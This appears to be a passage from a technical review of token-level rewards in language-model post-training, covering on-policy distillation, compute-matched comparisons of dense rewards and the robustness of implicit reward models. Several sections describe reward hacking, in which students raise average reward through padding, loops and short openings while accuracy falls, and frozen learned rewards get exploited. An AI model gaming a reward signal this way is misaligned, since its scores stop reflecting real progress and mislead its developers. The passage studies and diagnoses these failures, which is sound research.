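DPO's implicit reward compares a trained model with its reference model, and RTO keeps both frozen. On-policy distillation instead compares the teacher with the student, which changes during training. Once the student matches the teacher's probability of 0.98 for "Canberra", the reward for that word is zero.

The two rewards are closely related all the same. With π₀ for any reference model,

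log(q / π) = log(q / π₀) − log(π / π₀)

The first term is the teacher's implicit reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) both conclude that on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning on this reward, with reward and penalty weighted equally. The best policy is therefore the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* gives the reward a larger weight, λ, which pushes the best policy past the teacher. If π₀ is the student's starting distribution and λ is 2, the best policy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.0006, compared with the teacher's 0.02.

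A related method, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), compares the teacher with its own earlier version from before reinforcement learning. It uses the log-ratio of the two models' token probabilities as the reward for a different student, so the reward reflects only what reinforcement learning changed.

The source of the token rewards matters more than their formula. A DPO model learns its log-ratios from preferences, whereas a teacher's probabilities also reflect its habits of style and formatting. To direct the signal towards safety, *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) puts a written set of principles in the teacher's prompt but not in the student's. However, most evidence on how well on-policy distillation works comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers, not from human preferences.

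### What it gains

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating the Qwen3 developers' finding that distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. Fu and colleagues also list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation or a close variant.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without post-training. GRPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 4.5% to 22.4%, and distillation raised it to 28.1%. Distillation also used one response per prompt, while GRPO used eight. But the teacher was made by applying GRPO to the post-trained version of the same model. The comparison doesn't count the training of this teacher, so it is most relevant to developers who already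 have a good one.

The gains seem to come from making correct answers more frequent, not from teaching the student to solve new problems. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student improved from 20.9% to 37.1% on three years of AIME, close to its teacher's 39.3%. The researchers found no problem that only the trained student could solve after they sampled 256 solutions per problem from each model, gave the original student 768 more attempts wherever it seemed to have fallen behind, and checked the solutions by hand. The original student solved 73 problems and the trained one 65, but only the original got extra attempts, so the lower count doesn't show that the student lost any ability in training.

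A stronger teacher does not always help more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter teacher that scored 65.4% on its own brought the base student to 26.7%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that scored 50.2% brought it to 28.1%. To explain the difference, they compared each teacher's average reward per token on the student's correct and incorrect responses, and found that the larger teacher's was higher on the incorrect ones. The paper's account of this failure is partly inconsistent, because the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 with clipped rewards is about 2% in the text but 13.5% in the results table. When the student was the post-trained model, the larger teacher did better on three of four competitions.

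*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds, by swapping teachers in programming and mathematics, that a teacher's closeness to the student matters more than its strength. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher must offer capabilities the student has not met in training, so a teacher can be too similar to the student.

If no stronger model exists, developers can give a copy of the student a hint about the solution and use that copy as the teacher. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* that this did worse than GRPO at repairing code. They suggest that unimportant tokens dilute the signal in long tasks. However, their version added up the divergence over all tokens and subtracted the total from the response's reward, so the result is only weak evidence about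 rewarding each token separately.

### Uneven scores, loops and mismatched tokens

Fu and colleagues studied the standard method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B, a model fine-tuned from it, as the teacher. At the start of training, most sampled tokens had negative rewards, so the few with positive rewards had a large influence, even when they were filler words that did little for the solution.

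The teacher's scores were also unreliable on text that it would rarely generate. When the student fell into a loop, the teacher gave the repeated tokens about the same probabilities as the student did, so the student received almost no penalty for looping. This is probably because language models assign high probability to a sentence that has just appeared several times. In other cases, the teacher gave high probability to phrases that continued the reasoning after the student had reached an answer.

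A third fault arises when the two models split text into different tokens. The student may write the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, while the teacher would split the same characters differently. The teacher then assigns a low probability to the student's first token, even though both models would produce the same marker.

The remedy compares the two models on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens instead of on the single sampled token. It rescales both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over this set and trains the student to reduce the KL divergence between the two distributions. In the example with two cities, the loss is 0.90 whichever city the student writes, whereas the standard reward is +0.49 or −3.00 depending on the city. Fu and colleagues also stop the student from sampling very unlikely tokens, and in some runs they mask special tokens such as end markers. The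 table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in per cent.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| Sampled tokens | 36.4 |
| Sampled tokens, special tokens masked | 40.7 |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens, special tokens masked | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Masking alone produced 4.3 points of the 5.3-point improvement. When both versions used masking, the new comparison added only 0.8 points. The effect of masking is itself uncertain, because about three quarters of it comes from five more correct answers on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, each attempted once. A more reliable test used 32 attempts per question. The new comparison scored 23.6% and the standard one 21.6% when both excluded unlikely tokens, but 17.7% and 20.4% when neither did.

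The paper's headline gain of 19.8% is relative: mathematics accuracy rose from 34.8% to 41.7% when training alternated between mathematics and simulated household tasks. With masking, it rose from 36.6% to 38.6%. In the same alternating training, adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's 32 lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 26.9%, below the untrained student, although the same change had helped slightly in mathematics-only training. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

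Comparing more tokens probably can't cure the loops, because two models that both expect a repetition agree on the alternatives as well.

### Long and short ways to a better average

Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which a student can raise its average reward per token without solving more problems. The first is padding. If the first T₀ tokens of a response have a total reward of A, and filler with an average reward of f extends the response to T tokens, the average becomes

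A / T + f (T − T₀) / T

A wrong solution of 200 tokens with a total reward of −60 averages −0.30 per token. Adding 1,800 filler tokens at −0.01 each brings the average to −60 / 2,000 − 0.01 × 1,800 / 2,000 = −0.039. The average is almost eight times closer to zero, but the total has fallen from −60 to −78. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the average tends to f, the reward per filler token, as the response grows, and not to zero as they write. Padding therefore works best with text on which the two models agree.

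The second way is to stop early. Suppose the first 20 tokens restate the problem and earn +0.10 each, and the 180 tokens of reasoning that follow earn −0.20 each. Without counting the end marker, the full response averages −0.17 and the opening alone averages +0.10. But if the student stops with probability 0.5 where the teacher would stop with probability 0.0001, the marker earns −8.5 and the short response averages −0.31, which is worse than finishing. Stopping early therefore raises the average reward only if the teacher also gives the end marker a high enough probability, or if the training code doesn't score the marker properly.

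Both patterns appeared in training. In one setting, responses grew until they reached the length limit, which cut them off before the final answer. In another setting, the student ended up writing only short, safe openings. The average reward rose in both settings while accuracy fell.

The arithmetic explains why the average reward is a poor measure of progress, but it doesn't fully explain why students learn these habits. In the standard update, each token is weighted by its own reward, so filler isn't rewarded for raising the average. Filler can reduce the weight of earlier mistakes, but only when the loss averages over tokens. A more direct cause may be that the teacher's probabilities favour continuing a loop once the response contains one.

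Wang and colleagues limit extreme rewards by clipping or log-scaling them. Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. Log-scaling replaces each reward a with sign(a) · log(1 + |a|), which keeps the rewards in order. For example, it turns −3.00 into −1.39 and +0.49 into +0.40. The table shows the base student's average accuracy (%) on the seven benchmarks.

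| Rewards | 1.7-billion-parameter teacher | 4-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Clipped | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| Log-scaled | 30.4 | 26.8 |

Each remedy helped noticeably with one teacher but barely helped with the other. Clipping also kept responses shorter with the larger teacher. The base student paired with the smaller teacher collapsed into short openings, yet it scores 28.1% here with unchanged rewards, so that score was presumably measured before the collapse.

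### High scores for bad responses before training

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* shows that a teacher's scores can be misleading even before training begins. Cui and colleagues sampled responses from the initial student, ranked them by the teacher's average reward per token and divided them into ten equal groups.

With JustRL-1.5B, a teacher produced by reinforcement learning from the same model as the student, the ranking was sensible. Responses in higher groups were shorter and more often correct, with no severe repetition. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, responses in higher groups were longer, more repetitive, and more likely to reach the length limit. Correctness was close to zero even in the highest group. The preference for long, repetitive responses is stronger evidence against this teacher than the low correctness, because the student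 solved only 0.2% of the AIME problems and there were hardly any correct responses to rank.

A reward that measures agreement between the two models can be expected to favor loops. Averaged over the student's choices, this reward can't exceed zero, and it falls well below zero in ordinary reasoning, where the models differ. In a loop, both models are nearly certain of the next token, so the reward is close to zero and therefore higher than for ordinary reasoning.

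Training then amplified the pattern. The table compares the second teacher with its student on AIME.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Average length, tokens | Cut off at the limit, % | Severely repetitive, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The teacher almost never writes such text, so checking the teacher's answers would not have revealed the problem. The training loss did not reveal it either, because it converged as smoothly as in the successful run.

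Cui and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the teacher. The first leaves out of the loss any response that reaches the length limit. Average accuracy on the AIME and AMC competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, and the student recovered from its early drift towards long responses. The gain was 2.6 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but 0.5 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The second remedy first fine-tunes the student on worked solutions, so that it seldom writes the responses that the teacher overrates. This prevented the collapse, and average accuracy reached 16.4%, though part of the advantage comes from starting with a better student.

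*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses the correctness of the final answer to filter responses. It trains only on those where the teacher's signal points in a useful direction given the outcome. This requires an answer checker, which on-policy distillation otherwise doesn't need.

### Can a student game a fixed teacher?

A policy can exploit errors in a learned process reward model. Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that on-policy distillation avoids this problem. The teacher is fixed and there is no separately trained scorer, so the student can reduce its divergence from the teacher only by matching it on the scored tokens. Verma calls the signal "non-gameable relative to a fixed teacher, not unhackable", and warns that it still fails if the teacher is wrong or poorly suited to the text it scores.

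The core of the argument is sound. A learned reward model can give a nonsensical response a higher score than any good one, whereas no student can have a lower divergence from the teacher than the teacher itself. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a learned reward, the output of a model trained to distinguish the student's text from the teacher's. When this model was frozen, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, but training remained stable for thousands of steps when the model was continually updated.

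But the guarantee applies to a student that matches the teacher everywhere, and training stops well before that point. Until then, the tokens the teacher scores depend on what the student writes. Cui and colleagues' student moved towards text where agreeing with the teacher is easy, and its reward rose while its responses got worse. This is reward hacking in the sense used here, even though no one had trained a reward model.

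Verma's caveat about unsuitable teachers covers this case, but his main check would miss the problem. He recommends comparing a compressed copy of the teacher with the full-precision original, but a faithful copy would overrate the same loops as the original. The short trial run he also suggests might reveal the problem if it lasts long enough for the loops to spread. Ranking a sample of the student's responses by the teacher's reward, as Cui and colleagues did, can reveal it before training begins.

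## How much of the reported gain survives fair comparison?

Papers on token-level rewards typically report a lead of a few points over PPO or DPO. Such a lead may come from the placement of the rewards, but it may also come from an additional model, a lucky run, a judge's preferences or a poorly tuned baseline. Finer rewards can also use much more computation. In a large study of mathematical reasoning that gave both methods the same amount of computation, an accurate but compute-intensive dense reward did far worse than a single reward per response.

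### What else differed

The table compares the designs of five main experiments. B stands for billion parameters.

| Method | Main baseline | What else the new method had | Policy | Judge | Length control | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | PPO with an 8B reward model | An 8B DPO model, but a smaller reward model (1B) | 8B | Language model | Yes, and style control | Not stated |
| Q-RM | PPO with a response-level reward model of equal size | No extra data, but a search for its best loss settings | 3B | Program for mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo for instructions | For instructions | Not stated |
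| SCAR | PPO with the same reward model | Many extra reward-model scores per response | – | Learned reward, language models | None reported | 5 |
| Segment rewards | PPO with a response-level reward model | Position-dependent normalisers | 3.8B and 8B | Language model | On AlpacaEval 2 only | Not stated |
| TBPO | DPO | A small added network in one variant | 7B and 8B | Automatic tests, two language models for dialogue | None reported, but its answers were shorter | Not stated |

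SCAR's experiment is the most reliable in two respects: it uses the same reward model for both sides of the comparison, and it averages results over several random seeds. But its largest gains are in the learned reward, not in judges' preferences.

In the other experiments, the methods in the main comparison differ in more than where the rewards are placed, and the gaps were smaller in better-controlled runs. RTO's lead fell from 7.5 points to 5.9 when the baseline received the same rewards at the end of the response, and Q-RM's lead in mathematics fell from 5.9 points to 2.3 when the baseline was RLOO.

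### How a gap of a few points can arise

A judge's preference for longer responses can decide which method wins. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, sentence rewards beat whole-response rewards by 3.9 points on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate but lost by 1.5 points once the win rate was adjusted for response length.

The tests use few enough prompts that chance affects the scores. Chen and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.4 points for each plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate. With PPO, Q-RM led the response-level model by 2.8 points on that measure, which is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference if the two errors are independent. On a question-answering test where three reward models score the answers, Q-RM averaged 0.596 and the response-level model 0.561, with reported standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05.

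Results can vary from one training run to another, and testing on more prompts does not reveal that variation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics with two methods of choosing the training problems, using the same twelve seeds for both. One method was 1.7 points more accurate on average, but individual pairs of runs ranged from 3.9 points in its favour to 2.3 points against it. Results from several seeds can still mislead. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, six pairs of runs showed a gain of 1.0 point (p = 0.033), but eighteen new pairs showed no gain.

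Running more random seeds can't correct for a weak baseline. When Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose by 1.9 points, as much as the better way of choosing problems had added.

The PPO baselines in the RTO and Q-RM papers appear weak. In the RTO paper, GPT-4 preferred Zhong and colleagues' starting model to their PPO policy in 59 of 100 comparisons of Reddit summaries. In the Q-RM paper, Chen and colleagues' PPO policy with response-level rewards scored 27.2% on MATH, just below the starting model's 27.6%, while RLOO reached 31.5% with the same kind of reward model. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate for all methods but searched for the best loss settings only for Q-RM, and left the rival reward models at their recommended settings. Zhong and colleagues ran TDPO with α at 0.2, although its developers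 had chosen 0.5.

### A reward from sampled endings

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether dense rewards are worth the resources they require. They trained six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in 1,668 runs that took 1,468 GPU-hours. They tested dense rewards in only some of these runs, all on Qwen models in the equal-budget studies. Before each study, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, main comparisons and the margin within which they would call two methods equivalent. They kept these plans in the project's own files, not in a public registry.

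All the tasks are mathematics problems with numeric answers that a program can check. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, and the Monte-Carlo reward adds credit that differs between parts of the response. It cuts each response into six segments at five fixed positions, and the policy writes k new endings from each cut. The fraction of endings with a correct answer estimates the value of the text so far, and a segment's credit is the change in this estimate. If three of four endings are correct from the cut before a segment and one of four from the cut after it, the segment's credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50. The sampled endings directly estimate the value that PPO trains a value function to predict.

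With k = 4, each response needs 20 endings. If an ending is half as long as the response on average, the endings add ten times the response's length and account for 10/11, or 91%, of all generated tokens. Singh and colleagues measured the same share. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates with ordinary GRPO but only 50 with the Monte-Carlo reward.

### Results at equal budgets

In a five-seed study on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Monte-Carlo reward led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates but trailed it by 14.3 points when both had generated the same number of tokens. A second study used twelve new seeds and varied the number of endings. The table shows the difference in accuracy from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points.

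| Endings per cut | Tokens spent on endings | Updates within the budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because the endings are relatively fast to produce. The software generates them in large batches, and the policy never trains on them. With four endings per cut, a run used up the token budget in 0.14 hours on an H200 GPU, and GRPO took 0.43 hours. After 0.14 hours, GRPO was already 7.8 points ahead and led in all twelve seeds.

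Using fewer endings saved tokens without adding much noise, since the randomness of the endings made up only about 4% of the mean squared size of an update at k = 4. But even with one ending per cut, the gain didn't justify the extra tokens. At equal tokens, the four-ending reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 points on GSM8K. Each result is based on three seeds.

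The 14.3-point gap partly reflects a tight length limit. Responses could have at most 380 tokens, and 73% of the initial model's responses reached that limit. Each model learned partly to finish within the limit, and a model trained with a twelfth as many updates had less opportunity to learn this. At the end of training in the twelve-seed study, 67% of responses still hit the limit with four endings per cut, compared with 22% under GRPO. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal token budgets fell to 6.6 points.

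The table's comparisons at equal updates and equal training time were not part of the original plans. A later study, planned in advance, used the longer limit and eight seeds, and gave four variants as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget. The reward with four endings scored 3.3 points below GRPO. The reward with one ending scored 1.1 points below, but the 95% interval runs from 2.8 points below to 0.5 above.

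The remaining two variants were meant to get more from each sample. One adapted VinePPO, an earlier method that also estimates values from sampled endings, and took four update steps on each batch. It trailed by 1.1 points. The other trained on the endings instead of discarding them and trailed by 5.2 points, because its longer updates took 78% of the training time. The VinePPO paper reports that the original method reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and beat GRPO. The adapted version's result is not a failed replication, because the original samples nine endings at every reasoning step and uses a different training recipe.

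### Can the gradient predict the outcome?

Full training runs take a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance whether a reward's updates will raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues' alignment test first removes the part of an update that reweighting whole responses could also produce, leaving the part that only credit within responses can produce. It then measures the cosine of the angle between this remainder and the same part of a separate estimate of the accuracy gradient. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

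The Monte-Carlo reward had an average cosine of 0.84 with the reference gradient, which fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled its credits within each response. An implicit reward also scored −0.01, but this is weak evidence against RTO or PRIME because they take the log-ratio from a separately trained model. This test took it from the policy itself, which has no outside information about which tokens were good. The test also favors the Monte-Carlo reward, because the reference gradient comes from sampled endings too.

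A second test takes noise and cost into account. With u for a method's update and h for the estimated accuracy gradient, its efficiency is

(E⟨u, h⟩)² / E‖u‖²

where E is the average over batches. For a smooth objective, this is proportional to the largest gain one can expect from a single step. The reward with four endings was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. Per token, the test ranked one, two and four endings in the same order as training did.

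To predict accuracy from efficiency, Singh and colleagues assumed that a model trained with a reward half as efficient per token as GRPO would learn half as fast. This method overestimated accuracy for all five dense rewards they checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. An error that large could easily hide whether a reward is useful.

Two of the five rewards used a learned critic, a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's internal state without generating new endings. The first credits each segment with the change in predicted success, and the second subtracts the prediction from the final reward as a baseline. Per token, they appeared 1.36 and 1.15 times as efficient as GRPO. After training with 24 seeds on equal tokens, the first was 0.4 points behind GRPO, which is within the noise, and the second was 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic increased training time by nearly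 a quarter, and at equal training time the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

The critic was a crude predictor, however. On the initial policy, its squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.010 for the estimate from four endings. The true values had a variance of 0.076, so the critic explained only about a quarter of the variation. A more accurate critic might therefore have helped more.

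### Too much weight on the dense reward

In a separate set of runs, Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the Monte-Carlo credit relative to the correctness of the final answer. These runs used a higher learning rate and gave every method 32 updates, so the dense reward used far more computation. Despite the extra computation, results with weights between 0.25 and 1 were equivalent to GRPO's within 3 points across 14 seeds. With a weight of 5, final accuracy was 12.4 points below GRPO's.

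In the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, while the entropy of the policy's token choices rose from 0.21 to 0.58. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times as large as in the low-weight runs. Responses stayed about the same length. The alignment test score stayed at or above 0.969 throughout, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

Singh and colleagues consider the rising entropy and divergence consistent with overoptimisation, but there may be a more mundane explanation. In these runs, the added credits averaged zero within each response, so they carried little information about which responses were correct overall. At a weight of 5, they may have overwhelmed the signal from the final answers. The alignment test doesn't measure updates that only reweight whole responses, so it could fail to detect this loss. The size of the updates may also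 have mattered.

### A small gain that did survive

The equal-budget comparisons were sensitive enough to detect small improvements. GRPO learns nothing from groups with identical scores, so Singh and colleagues used a critic to find problems of medium difficulty. At each update, they chose from 24 problems the six with predicted success closest to one half, plus two at random.

With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B over 54 seeds and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B over 60 seeds. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also appeared on 1,543 test problems that earlier studies hadn't used. Choosing at random from the same 24 problems brought no clear gain.

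The method mostly helped when the policy was likely to fail on more than half of the candidate problems. This rule predicted the result in five of six planned tests, but the gain it predicted for a Llama model didn't appear. The benefit also came largely from faster learning early in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, training for twice as long reduced the lead from 1.9 points to 0.5, which is within the noise. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a learning rate that started twice as high and then declined brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of the new method.

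The answer checker affected training too. By default, it accepted the last number in a response if the policy hadn't put its answer in the required box. In some runs, the policy gradually stopped using the box, which could distort comparisons between methods. Requiring the box prevented this change in format without lowering accuracy.

### Which methods does the result affect?

The large losses apply to rewards that require generating new text at many points in every response. The result is strongest for small Qwen models on mathematics with checkable answers. Larger models might use a dense reward differently, and generating text from fewer or better-chosen points could reduce the compute it needs. Singh and colleagues also used one learning rate for all methods in their main comparisons. A run with only 50 updates might have benefited from a higher rate, so the Monte-Carlo reward may itself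 have been lightly tuned.

Most of the preference-based methods generate no additional text. RTO, Q-RM, ABC and RED obtain their token scores by running models over a response that the policy has already written. Counting generated tokens would therefore barely change their results, but counting GPU-hours could. Zhong and colleagues argue that RTO needs about the same computing resources as PPO, because its small value function offsets those used by the DPO model, but their main comparison fixes the training data, not the training time. Counting GPU-hours is more likely to change SCAR's results, because it needs many reward-model scores per response.

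The learned critic is the closest test of these less compute-intensive rewards because it also needs no additional text. Its result suggests that even modest overhead can cancel a gain of less than a point. But the critic was a crude predictor added to GRPO, and RTO's ablations suggest that token-level shaping may help PPO more. A fair test on human preferences would give PPO the GPU-hours that RTO uses for its DPO model and tune both methods equally well.

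## Which token patterns do reward models overfit?

Earlier sections described two possible cases of reward-model overfitting, a DPO reward that favoured line breaks and a token-level model that kept rewarding parts of a repeated sentence. The best-documented pattern is reliance on exact wording. It mainly affects implicit reward models, which supply the token rewards in RTO and PRIME.

### How a paraphrase can lose reward

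Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit and explicit reward models that started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model computes its reward by applying a linear layer to its last internal state, as in standard RLHF, while the implicit model uses DPO's scaled log-ratio.

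To see why this matters, suppose a single training step updates only the last layer, so the model's internal states stay fixed. A prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.4, "sure" with 0.3, "no" with 0.2 and "never" with 0.1. The chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected one is "no".

In the implicit model, the step raises the logit of "yes" by some amount, here called one unit, lowers the logit of "no" by the same amount, and leaves the other two logits unchanged. Keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1 then subtracts about 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 units from every log-probability. So "yes" gains 0.8 units, "no" loses 1.2, and "sure" and "never" lose 0.2 each. "Sure" has lost reward although it means the same as "yes", and the model is no better than before at telling "sure" from "never".

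In the explicit model, the reward of a new answer changes in proportion to

⟨ h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩

where h is the internal state after the answer and the brackets stand for the inner product. "Sure" gains reward if its state is more like that of "yes" than that of "no". This is likely, since language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways.

For longer responses, the change in implicit reward is a sum over all pairs that combine one token from the new response with one from a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the states before the two tokens, times a coefficient between −2 and 2. For a chosen training response, the coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when each token would be probable in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the reward of a chosen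 response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of it.

Razin and colleagues consider one-token responses and fixed internal states. They prove that, however long training lasts, the implicit model ranks only 50% of pairs correctly if their answers never appeared in training. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the internal states separate good answers from bad ones.

The researchers tested the idea by training all of the models' weights on 80 statements. The chosen responses used four ways of agreeing, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones used four ways of disagreeing, such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these phrasings perfectly, even for new statements. The researchers then substituted other phrasings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still made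 no mistakes, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, averaged over four language models and three seeds.

A score so far below chance means the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreeing responses. The choice of phrases may explain this. The new agreeing responses all begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing responses in training. A model that had learned to assign a low probability to "My" as the first word could get these pairs wrong regardless of the rest of the response.

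### Rewording, translation and new subjects

The main experiment used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds per model and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 reworded or translated the test responses. The researchers checked 40 rewordings by hand and judged 39 faithful. RewardMATH is a set of preference pairs in mathematics. The last two columns give the percentage of matched comparisons that each kind won, counting gaps of less than a point as ties.

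| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy, % | Implicit accuracy, % | Explicit wins, % | Implicit wins, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 100 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 100 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 72 | 11 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 89 | 0 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 22 | 78 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 39 | 39 |
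| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 0 | 72 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording. The explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, but they already led by 10.6 points on the original responses. Rewording lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. The researchers respond that the original test is also a change of wording, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That fits the theory, but the implicit models' lower accuracy could have other causes.

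A second experiment, with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, gives stronger support. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit models only 51.5%, barely above chance. Razin and colleagues count the switch between datasets as a change of wording because both cover mathematics, although the datasets may differ in other ways.

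Implicit models often did as well as explicit models or better when tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, as the last three rows of the table show for models trained on chat. Among models trained on mathematics, the implicit ones ranked 74.0% of the code pairs correctly and the explicit ones 60.4%, though both fell below 50% on chat. The paper does not establish why.

Razin and colleagues also tried two variants with an 8-billion-parameter model. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. It also remained when they made the explicit model score the average of its internal states over the whole response. Because the scoring layer is linear, this second variant is equivalent to scoring every token and averaging the scores, as several token-level reward models do. Averaging token scores seems to keep the explicit model's advantage.

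The study measures only how well models rank whole responses. We can reasonably infer that the reward on a single token is unreliable for the same reason, since a response's implicit reward is the sum of its token rewards and the theory compares responses token by token.

An earlier comparison by Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found a smaller gap. They trained three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time, then tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on other datasets. On the new pairs, explicit reward models were more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, which is effectively a tie. On other datasets, they were more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

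The tie is hard to reconcile with the 10.6-point gap on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues' small training set could explain the discrepancy, but Nikulkov also found a gap after training on 90% of an 80,000-pair dataset. With Qwen3 models, that gap grew from 5.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.9 at 32 billion. Lin and colleagues also found explicit models more accurate when the test data changed from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news. The implicit models' advantage on new subjects may therefore be limited to mathematics and code.

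The difference carried over to policies. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, then ran two more rounds on new pairs labelled by either an explicit or an implicit reward model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

### Must an implicit model learn to write?

Some researchers had suggested a different explanation. Raising a response's implicit reward also raises its probability, so an implicit reward model seems to have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. It should therefore do worse on tasks where writing a good response is harder than judging one.

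Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones and still rarely generate a correct one. The reward depends on the ratio of the model's probability for a response to the reference model's, so a very improbable response can still have a high reward. The model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of generating a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ / β). With β = 0.01 and a margin of 0.05, that factor is 148, so a model that was correct once in a million attempts would become correct at most about once in 7,000.

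They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find in large networks. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. But when they sampled one route per network from the implicit model, none was valid, even for the training networks.

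A model can therefore learn to judge text without learning to write it. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where DPO training made a model better at picking solutions but worse at producing them. Combining the two roles could still reduce accuracy somewhat in open-ended chat, which is much less uniform than lists of points.

### The end marker

DPO's changes to token probabilities also show reliance on particular tokens. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with several values of β, then averaged each token's log-ratio over held-out responses. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, but a small share changed enormously. These extreme changes were more common with smaller values of β, which weaken the KL constraint. A log-ratio of −10,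 for example, means a token has become about 22,000 times less likely.

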